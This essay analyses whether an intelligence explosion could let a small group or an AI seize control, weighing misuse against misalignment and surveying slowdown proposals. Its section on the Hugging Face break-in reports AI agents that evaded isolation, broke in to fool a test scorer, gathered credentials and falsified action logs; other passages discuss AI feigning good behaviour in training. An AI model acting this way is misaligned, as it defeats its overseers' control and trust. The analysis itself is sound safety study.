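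People have sometimes forecast unprecedented events correctly. Nobody had produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction before December 1942, but physicists had good reason to expect one. They knew that each splitting atom released neutrons, and that the reaction would grow if, on average, more than one of these split another atom. Enrico Fermi's team measured this average in smaller piles of uranium and graphite before building one large enough to work. The growth model for AI research has a similar threshold, at r = 1, but published estimates of r fall on both sides of it. The forecast of an intelligence explosion is therefore much less secure than the physicists' was.

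Chan and colleagues also note a partial precedent in chip design, where better computer chips already run the tools that engineers use to design the next chips. AI would do a larger share of the work. They estimate that after full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would make the automated research workforce 100 times larger within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

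AI passed through the human range quickly in Go. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, that Go programs took only about a year to progress from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. This is good evidence that human ability is not a natural ceiling. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AI has moved through the human range more slowly in research. In 2023, the best systems could do AI research tasks that take a person seconds. Today's best systems can do some that take experts hours or days, but still fail at others.

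Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports a talk in which Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems. A state or a large company would presumably count, since it can do things that none of its members could do alone. There is plenty of historical evidence about how such bodies gain and lose power. However, they have always consisted of people who could refuse orders or leave, and some fear that a ruler with obedient AI would no longer need those people.

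### Many steps at once

The full scenario needs all five links described at the start: AI takes over AI research, progress accelerates sharply, one actor pulls far ahead, capability becomes power, and the AI obeys a small group. If the links were independent and each had probability p, the whole story would have probability p^5. The result falls quickly as the number of steps grows:

| Probability of each step | Three steps | Five steps | Ten steps |
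|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

Someone who gives each of the five links a 50% chance should therefore give the whole story a chance of about 3%. Even at 80% per link, the chance is only about 33%, so a sceptic can doubt the story without finding any single step absurd.

But the answer depends on how many steps we divide the story into. Forethought describes an AI-enabled coup in three: humanity develops superhuman AI, a small group controls it, and the AI seizes power for that group. At 50% each, these give 13%, four times as much as the five-link version. More can go wrong in a broad step, so 50% for a broad step is a bolder claim than 50% for a narrow one. We could also split or combine Luuk's conditions for a fast catastrophe.

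The links also affect each other. The correct calculation is

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4)

and the later terms can be much higher than the same links would be on their own. If Cotra is right that an intelligence explosion could make a lead of a few months enormous, anyone who accepts the second link should find the third more likely than before.

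A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research has few bottlenecks. If it has few, every link has an 80% chance, and if it has many, every link has a 20% chance. Taken alone, each link still has a 50% chance. But the probability of the whole story is now

0.5 × 0.8^5 + 0.5 × 0.2^5 ≈ 16%

which is about five times the 3% that we get by treating the links as independent.

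Some links can also make others less likely. Very rapid progress would leave less time to make AI reliably obedient, so the second link could make the fifth less likely. If a company or state were visibly pulling ahead, others would have more reason to interfere. The true probability is therefore not necessarily higher than the result of multiplying the links' separate probabilities.

People are also tempted to set the individual probabilities too low in a long chain. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. At 50% per stage, this gave Trump about a 2% chance, but he won the nomination. The later stages should have had much higher probabilities, because passing the early ones would be evidence that Trump had the support he needed for the rest. Yudkowsky cites this as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage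 fallacy. He argues that people hesitate to give any step a probability of 97%, and each extra step then lowers the total further.

One famous failure doesn't prove that such estimates are usually too low, since things with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Psychologists have also found that people can overestimate the chance of an event when it is described in more detail. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States was to suspend diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union the next year. A second group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the United States would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Adding the invasion made the story more convincing, and detailed accounts of how a chief executive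 might take over the world could also make readers overestimate the chance of it happening.

The remaining reply is that a small group could take control by several routes. If three independent routes each had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. The total would be lower if all three depended on the same thing, such as AI that reliably obeys. Forethought's routes to a coup share that requirement, but many don't need very fast progress, so doubts about foom weaken the case for only some routes.

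In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Rose Hadshar described how a small group could take control without a coup. In her scenario, Americans keep voting, and they elect whichever candidate offers the most generous material benefits. They accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people read and believe, until a handful of people control the political decisions that matter.

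In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could also lose their influence through small improvements in AI, without a sudden jump or any plan to seize power. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to take part. As AI replaces workers and decision-makers, that need disappears, and organisations that resist the change lose out to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues fear that humanity as a whole could permanently lose control this way. This possibility makes it more likely that most people end up powerless, but not necessarily that a small group ends up in charge.

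### Extrapolations and guesses

Small changes in a trend can produce very different forecasts. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI could automate AI research projects that last several months. These extrapolations rely on METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete, which at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three since 2024. If a system could reliably do one day's work in September 2026, then after 21 months of doubling every three months it could do 128 days' work, or about half a working year. If the old rate returned, it could do only eight days' work by then.

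Other forecasts rely more on judgement. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. It noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, within five years. These predictions come from a small team and three chief executives, and they cover when such AI might arrive but not who would control it.

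The November 2026 estimate in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, is closer to the question. It gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem.

More than half of the risk comes from routes that include a head of government. The two most likely of these are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes through the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%. According to nonplus, the main obstacle to those routes is the company's own government, which could notice the growing threat and act against it. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War partly supports this, although courts blocked the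 government's measures.

The 23% includes takeovers that follow decades of slow progress, so it is not an estimate of the danger from foom alone. It also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Someone who gave superintelligence this century an 80% chance, and solved alignment a 60% chance if it came, would put the chance of such a takeover at 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.23, or about 11%. They would then have to add any chance of a takeover with weaker AI or imperfect alignment. The figure also excludes takeovers by larger groups, such as a ruling party of 200 people.

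The author, nonplus, guessed some probabilities directly and calculated others with a simple model, but the model's inputs were also gut judgements, only more detailed. Such a model can make a person's beliefs consistent with each other and show which of them matter most, but it doesn't add evidence.

Multiplying probabilities can also magnify errors. Suppose three things must happen for a company chief to take control, and a forecaster gives them probabilities of 40%, 50% and 40%. The product is 8%. If each guess is ten percentage points too low, the product should be 15%, and if each is ten points too high, under 4%. Few people could confidently say whether an event like this had a 40% or 50% chance. The author says the ranges are wide, and the order of the routes probably deserves more trust than the numbers.

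In the summer of 2022, the research group AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them replied, about 17% of those contacted. One question described an argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Of those who answered, 54% thought the argument had about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. The low response rate may have skewed this result, and people answered before the release of ChatGPT. AI researchers also aren't necessarily experts on how fast technology will develop.

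*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites another survey, in which just over half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance that human failure to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. One reader of the paper wanted to know where figures of around 10% came from, but the survey doesn't show how respondents arrived at their estimates.

Even a single expert can give very different figures. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. According to Bensinger and colleagues, he also said in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. The two statements may cover different periods, but the difference is a reason not to rely heavily on any single quoted percentage.

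Many published figures are estimates of different things. Christiano's one chance in three was about how suddenly world output would grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse's better-than-even odds were about a century's worth of technological progress happening in a decade. Neither is a probability that a small group takes control, so averaging them with the 23% would produce a number with no clear meaning.

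### Who gains from the story?

O'Sullivan objects mainly to how people use the forecasts. He observes that the loudest warnings about superintelligence come from the people building it. By warning of catastrophe, they present themselves as reluctant guardians who need huge investments, little regulation and the freedom to decide for everyone else. He calls the prophecy "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He thinks it also distracts from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers who must keep up with a pace set by software.

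O'Sullivan cites the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 as evidence. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and Altman soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company put profit ahead of its mission to protect humanity as soon as the two conflicted. The employees may have had other motives, including a belief that the board was wrong. But the episode shows that a formal check on an AI company's leader could fail within days, even without superintelligence.

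O'Sullivan's evidence that speculative dangers dominate policy is weaker. He says that a 2023 American executive order put its strongest obligations on large future models, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared. He also acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms. He doesn't try to estimate how much attention such harms would receive if people stopped talking about superintelligence.

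The kind of language he criticises is easy to find. A month after his essay, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) of a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", in which humanity would receive "almost unimaginable power". If AI companies decide how quickly to build such systems, calling the result inevitable obscures their choice. But Amodei also warns against thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way and against demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

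In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) made a different political complaint, that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the public's consent, despite their talk of respecting democracy. This objection can hold even if the danger is real. Later the same month, in *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) argued that AI safety had gone mainstream through what looked like a coordinated effort to publicise Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Torres attributed the effort to "TESCREAL" people, a label for overlapping movements including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism.

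A claim spread by a campaign may be true, and a person who profits from a prediction may still be right. The AI Futures Project answers the charge of hype by saying that it doesn't want to promote AI, but sincere people can also be wrong. To find out whether AI will speed up its own development, we have to look at the evidence about research, chips and bottlenecks, whoever presents it.

Motive matters when outsiders can't check a claim. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the company's pace of progress, so readers have to rely partly on trust. Motive also matters when probabilities are based on intuition. Forethought raises donations for research on these dangers, advises staff at leading AI companies, and says its research led to the creation of a venture capital firm. None of this shows that the 23% is too high, but people who choose to work on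 a danger are likely to take it more seriously than people who don't.

O'Sullivan's theory also explains some warnings better than others. A company can use fear of a rogue machine, or of China getting there first, to argue that it should be the one to build superintelligence. Fear that its own chief executive might seize power helps that case much less. O'Sullivan disputes how people talk about superintelligence, but he also worries that the public has let a small group of technologists determine its future.

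The idea has also spread far beyond the writers who first developed it. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues published a call for urgent attention to a possible intelligence explosion. Its 22 authors include Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and researchers from several universities and policy organisations. Some of them work for companies that benefit from excitement about AI. However, they ask governments to consider making such companies report on their automated research and admit outside auditors, which suggests that they aren't only seeking investment and freedom from oversight.

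They don't know how large any acceleration would be or how long it would last, and they lack data on which research tasks will be hard to automate. If AI became superhuman in only a few fields at first, society would have more time to respond. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much if experiments, supply chains and regulation held it back. Capabilities might spread widely enough to preserve the existing checks on power, and AI that mainly helped defenders could make the world more stable.

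Chan and colleagues put no overall probability on an intelligence explosion. They base their case for urgency on how much could go wrong and how little time there might be to react. This is a strong argument for cheap precautions, such as collecting better data on how far companies have automated their research, but a weaker one for measures that would be expensive or give governments dangerous new powers. Whether those measures are worthwhile depends much more on how likely the scenario is.

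## Is human misuse a greater danger than AI acting on its own?

Governments and AI companies can't take every precaution at once, so it would help to know whether to worry more about people misusing AI or about AI acting on its own. That depends on how likely each danger is, how bad it would be, and how much further work on it would help. The greater danger by one of these measures may not be the greater by another. Car crashes, for example, are far more likely than nuclear war, but a nuclear war would be far worse, and a government can't work out from either fact where its next million dollars would save the most lives.

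Human misuse of AI ranges from fraud to dictatorship, and AI acting on its own ranges from cheating on a test to wiping out humanity. The argument about superintelligence is mostly about the extremes, human takeover and AI takeover.

### How obedience links the two dangers

A small group can use superintelligence to rule only while the AI obeys them. Better alignment therefore lowers the risk that AI takes control on its own, but it can raise the risk that people use AI to take control.

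In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) ask whether reducing the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI means increasing the risk of catastrophe from misuse. They conclude that the size of this tradeoff depends on circumstances, and that an alignment method could in principle make AI safer without making misuse easier. But they argue that many current methods, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

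A small model shows how the tradeoff works. Suppose someone builds superintelligence, and a is the probability that it obeys its owners. If it doesn't obey, it takes over with probability t. If it does obey, a small group uses it to take control with probability m. Then

P(AI takeover) = (1 − a)·t

P(human takeover) = a·m

The numbers in this table are invented, with t at 60% and m at 20%:

| Chance that the AI obeys (a) | AI takeover | Human takeover | Either one |
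|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 4% | 52% |
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| 90% | 6% | 18% | 24% |

As alignment improves, human takeover becomes more likely, but the total risk of takeover still falls because t is larger than m. Human takeover becomes more likely than AI takeover once a passes 75%. If m were 70% instead, raising a from 50% to 90% would increase the total from 65% to 69%. The 23% estimate by nonplus assumes that someone has solved alignment, so it is roughly an estimate of m. Comparing the two dangers also requires values for a and t.

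The model treats obedience as all or nothing. A real AI system might follow ordinary instructions but refuse to help anyone seize power, which would lower m without lowering a. It might also obey for years and then stop.

### Which is more likely?

People have seized power throughout history, so we don't need a new theory to explain why someone would want it. With obedient AI, a plotter would not have to depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse. Several people might also be in a position to try. If ten people each had an independent 2% chance of taking over, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 18%. The real figure could be lower, since people with equally good AI might hold each other back.

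AI has no record of seizing power, so people who fear an AI takeover have to explain why a machine would seek it. They usually cite instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. An AI system that wanted to cure diseases and one that wanted to win at chess would both do better if they had more computers and nobody could shut them down.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that a moderate amount of power may serve a goal about as well as an enormous amount, and that trying to overthrow humanity has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on the goal. Someone who wants to have fun tonight doesn't need to rule the world, but an AI system trying to maximise pleasure everywhere could always use more resources. They add that the downsides of overthrowing humanity would be very small for a sufficiently superior AI. This second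 point is much stronger after a fast takeoff than during a slow one, because a system only slightly stronger than its opponents would risk losing everything.

AI might also have no overall goal. Training could instead give it a collection of habits for different situations, which is how much of human behaviour seems to work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a system able to do every kind of intellectual work would have to plan, and that a good planner would see the value of power. Even a collection of habits could include grabbing resources, if that had been useful in training. They consider the argument for AI takeover credible but not established.

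Nobody, including people plotting a coup with AI, can yet guarantee that a highly capable AI system will obey. The plotters would have to trust the AI with weapons, computer networks and plans, and they couldn't recruit many people to watch it, because most would oppose the coup. A disloyal system would therefore have an unusually good opportunity to take power for itself. It might even leave the human ruler in office for a while, because foreign governments would rather deal with a person, so an AI takeover could at first look like a human one.

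Human misuse looks more likely than AI acting on its own to lead to limited forms of power. A president could use AI to dominate one country long before any AI system could defeat everyone by itself. Whether humans or AI are more likely to take permanent control of the world depends mostly on whether alignment succeeds, and nobody knows whether it will.

### Which would be worse?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the coup report, questions the intuition that even a cruel human dictator would be better than a machine with no interest in people. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, he expects future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can monitor it far more closely than anyone can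 monitor a person.

We have to compare the people who would seize control of the world with the AI systems that would, since a typical person or AI system wouldn't. This comparison makes AI look worse, because we know much less about what it will value.

AI systems could have better values than humans on average, yet those that seize power could have worse values than the humans who do. Suppose we could score everyone's values, and the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AI systems. If only those who score below −2 would seize power, the humans who do so would average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6.

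Davidson then questions this picture, suggesting that whether an AI system seizes power may depend more on whether it accepts human control than on what it ultimately values. Developers could fail to make it accept control but still make it care about people. A human who took over would probably be more self-obsessed and ruthless than most people, and might act out of revenge or sadism, motives Davidson thinks are less likely in AI. He also expects a superintelligent AI to make fewer disastrous mistakes as ruler than a human would, though a human ruler who followed such an AI's advice could avoid them too.

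Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He admits that he is extrapolating from today's polite chatbots. Future systems may do most of their training on automated tasks that reward getting things done, and an AI shaped mainly by such tasks might use the future for something people would find worthless.

In the LessWrong discussion, also titled *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a commenter called evhub agreed with Davidson only if alignment turns out to be easy, because if it is hard, AI is both more likely to take over and more likely to have terrible values when it does. Another commenter pointed out that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning have often learned goals their developers didn't intend. One system that was supposed to look for tumours learned to look for rulers. A third commenter argued that a sufficiently capable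 AI system would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because that would help it gain power later. If so, the good behaviour of current systems is little evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the most pessimistic view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers don't choose what an AI system ends up wanting, because they train it instead of designing it piece by piece. In their view, a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly want something other than human welfare. They argue that it would then kill everyone, either to remove a possible obstacle or as a side effect of using the Earth's resources.

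Most human rulers would want other people to exist, if only to admire or fear them. One LessWrong commenter doubted that this would protect anyone, because no person has ever had enough power to test it. Past tyrants needed followers, but a ruler with superintelligence could kill most people and live among AI companions. Another replied that as long as some people survived, they might one day recover, which extinction would rule out.

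That reply is the best reason to consider AI takeover worse than human takeover. The reason is weaker if an AI takeover would usually leave people alive, as Davidson's more optimistic view suggests, or if a human ruler could make their control permanent. A ruler who wanted to cause suffering on a huge scale could also bring about something worse than extinction.

The number of rulers matters as well. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* asks how many people should share power if the aim is to make the best use of the universe's resources. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the right values and would devote most of their resources to them. A ruling group of 25 randomly chosen people would have about a 0.25% chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 would have about a 63% chance. If most of the others cared little about distant galaxies, that one person could acquire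 much of the resources there and use them well.

On this narrow view, the article estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, but warns that this result is very sensitive to guesses. Its estimates of how common such people are range from one in four to one in a million, and at one in four, even a group of 25 would almost certainly include one. The article also makes a simpler and more convincing argument that a sole ruler may hear only from flatterers and obedient AI, whereas even ten or a hundred rulers with different views could challenge each other. A takeover by one person could therefore be considerably worse than one in which several rival groups had to share power.

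### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot".

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many were working on tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned task and joined anyway.

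The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions, though the successful cases METR found were all small. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. These findings are somewhat uncertain because the records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI to read them.

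OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training, which had rewarded similar kinds of cheating. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Many agents already had the right answer by cheating but believed the scorer would check how they had got it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

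The incident supports part of the argument that AI could take over on its own. The agents had a modest aim, but they collected passwords and access to other computers because these might be useful, much as instrumental convergence predicts. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety-testing company Apollo Research, called the incident clear evidence that society doesn't yet know how to make such agents fully safe (Fortune, 2026).

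However, trying to get a better test score is very different from trying to rule. OpenAI had run the test with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Human negligence therefore contributed, but this was not misuse, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack.

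### People attacking with AI

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the British government's National Cyber Security Centre had seen attacks by people using AI become much more common since September. Attackers were combining widely available hacking tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of these tools.

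The AI hacking tools work quickly, search exhaustively, learn from their failures at once and cost little to run. But the NCSC found they exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave the typical attacker no new abilities. They were also easy to detect, and ordinary good security could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

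Misuse accounts for more incidents today than AI acting on its own, but we can infer little from the number of small incidents about the chance of a very large one. The criminals used AI that almost anyone could get, whereas a human takeover is most plausible when a few people have AI that nobody else can match. The agents at OpenAI were also too weak to resist once people noticed them. A superintelligence or its owner might behave differently if they knew that nobody could stop them.

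The two sets of attacks also happened within a few months of each other. AI can evidently follow criminals' instructions and still attack a company on its own. Both dangers could therefore grow at the same time while alignment is only partly successful.

### Where extra work would help most

The less likely or less terrible of the two dangers can still deserve more effort. In the invented model, halving m from 20% to 10% lowers the chance of a human takeover by two percentage points when a is 20%, and by nine when a is 90%. Work against misuse therefore becomes more valuable as alignment improves. With m at 20%, raising a by ten points lowers the chance of an AI takeover by six points and raises the chance of a human takeover by two, whatever value a starts from.

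Far fewer people seem to work on preventing AI-enabled coups than on alignment, so an additional researcher might make more difference there. But preventing a human takeover could also change the chance of an AI takeover. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. If a human ruler would end a reckless race to build stronger AI, the expected loss from the human takeover would be smaller than from letting the race continue, provided the race had more than a 10% chance of ending in an AI takeover.

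A human coup may reduce the risk of an AI takeover less than it seems. If a coup leader relied on AI and it really did hand over power, alignment was probably working fairly well, so the risk of an AI takeover may already have been low. Seizing one country also wouldn't necessarily end the race with others. Still, anyone who proposes a measure against one danger should check its effect on the other.

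For people deciding whether to work on alignment, the relevant comparison is between human misuse and the AI takeovers their work might prevent. One LessWrong commenter noted that this work matters most when alignment would otherwise only just fail. An almost aligned AI may keep some human values, so the takeover they prevent could be milder than average. Even if they succeeded, it would still matter who controlled the AI.

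### Power without a villain

Some people reject the distinction between human and AI takeover. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that anyone who took over the world would depend on AI to observe, decide and act, and that any AI that took over would be a product of human design and training. We could therefore treat both as extreme concentrations of power, in which a person or an AI escapes the limits that courts, elections, rivals and workers now place on rulers. The difference might matter little to people who had lost all influence.

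Considering human misuse and AI acting on its own together is useful for finding causes they share. But it hides a difference between them, because evidence that AI is obedient is reassuring about AI acting on its own and alarming about human misuse. AI could also take power from people without concentrating it, if thousands of separate AI systems came to run different parts of the world and none of them ruled the rest.

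Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, a process that could happen without anyone plotting to take control or any AI rebelling. They give the example of coffee, which people can reliably buy because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyers also earn money from their work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and ordinary people would have less influence over what the economy produced.

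The process could begin before AI is good enough to replace people. If companies expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train anyone for it, and people have less reason to learn it. Workers then become less skilled, which makes replacing them more attractive.

In the milder outcome, people control a shrinking share of the economy but may not notice because they are growing richer. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford basic necessities, even though the economy is booming.

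Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems is not enough. Each system could do exactly what its owner wanted while competition pushed every owner to leave more decisions to AI. Humanity could still lose control this way, even if a were 100% and m were zero in the earlier model.

An obvious objection is that people would notice and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens it but leave out the feedback that could slow or reverse it. Workers can organise, voters can turn against AI, and countries can adopt it at different speeds. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail and withdraw their money, it fails even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of superintelligence could cause a social upheaval before superintelligence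 exists.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making resistance harder. Jedlička is probably right that a long, quiet decline is too simple a forecast. But resistance might not return power to ordinary people. A government facing mass unrest over AI could claim emergency powers and use AI to enforce them, so a decline that nobody planned could lead to a deliberate seizure of power.

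## What could stop one group from taking control?

A small group could take control only if all five steps in the chain happened, so a safeguard can work by blocking just one. Current proposals would slow the acceleration, keep any one developer from getting far ahead, or make AI refuse to help a few people seize power. AI companies have tried some of these ideas voluntarily, but by early December 2026 Congress had not made any of them law.

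### Slowing the acceleration

Governments can't respond to an acceleration they don't know about. Chan and colleagues therefore want them to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. The spending figures would help economists estimate r, which determines whether automated research speeds up or fades. Existing rules, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what companies must measure. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI choose which figures to publish.

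Reporting takes little effort and gives officials little power to abuse. But it doesn't slow AI development, and a government that received alarming figures would still need a way to act on them. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing for this, for example by working out with data centre operators how to pause particular AI research projects.

Dario Amodei wants a legal limit on the speed of AI progress. He first called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines possible legislation. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

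The plan that Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI* would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks each time they began training a model or using it internally, and give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. Companies also couldn't pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. The most novel part is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.

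Such a wait would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, the time each round of improvement takes. Suppose each generation has to come from the one before it, and the work itself takes no time at all:

| Wait | Most generations in a year | Total wait over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | 6 | about a year |
| 90 days | 4 | about a year and a half |

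If each generation takes 90 days of work, a 90-day wait halves the pace. If AI shortened the work to ten days, the same wait would cut the pace to a tenth. The rule would therefore slow a company most during an explosion, when slowing down matters most. The actual effect would be smaller, because older models could keep doing research during the wait. A company might also try to avoid the rule by making many improvements, each too small to count as significant.

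Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which it can still use a new model for safety and security work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this far too short. He assumes, optimistically, that AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement took off. Even under that assumption, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

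Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It is substantial for a company whose rivals are only a few months behind. But Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic can end them at any time.

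A law that bound only American companies could also let China catch up. Amodei thinks the American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If the required wait delayed each generation of models by a full 90 days and Chinese developers didn't slow down, the lead would be gone after two to four generations. He therefore wants tighter export controls as well.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh notes, but President Trump could veto a bill. Amodei's proposals have also met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

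California may act sooner through SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 8. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, describe and support it in *Analyzing SB 27*. From April 2027, the bill would make the largest developers wait before using a new model for frontier research, and would cap the share of their computing power they could use for such research. Unlike the wait, the cap would also slow research by older models.

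OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

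The proposal has large gaps. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to one that didn't. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which Anthropic's Jared Kaplan considers easy to game. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but hard to refute until somebody proposes a numerical limit. However, OpenAI reports that an agent's escape from a training environment led it to suspend both training and tests of its strongest models in September, so a company will sometimes stop without a law requiring it.

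Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's November 2026 article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. If everyone obeyed a ban on superintelligence, it would prevent people from using one to take control and prevent one from taking control itself. But lawmakers would have to define the forbidden traits without outlawing useful AI, and an American law couldn't stop a project abroad.

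### Keeping leads small

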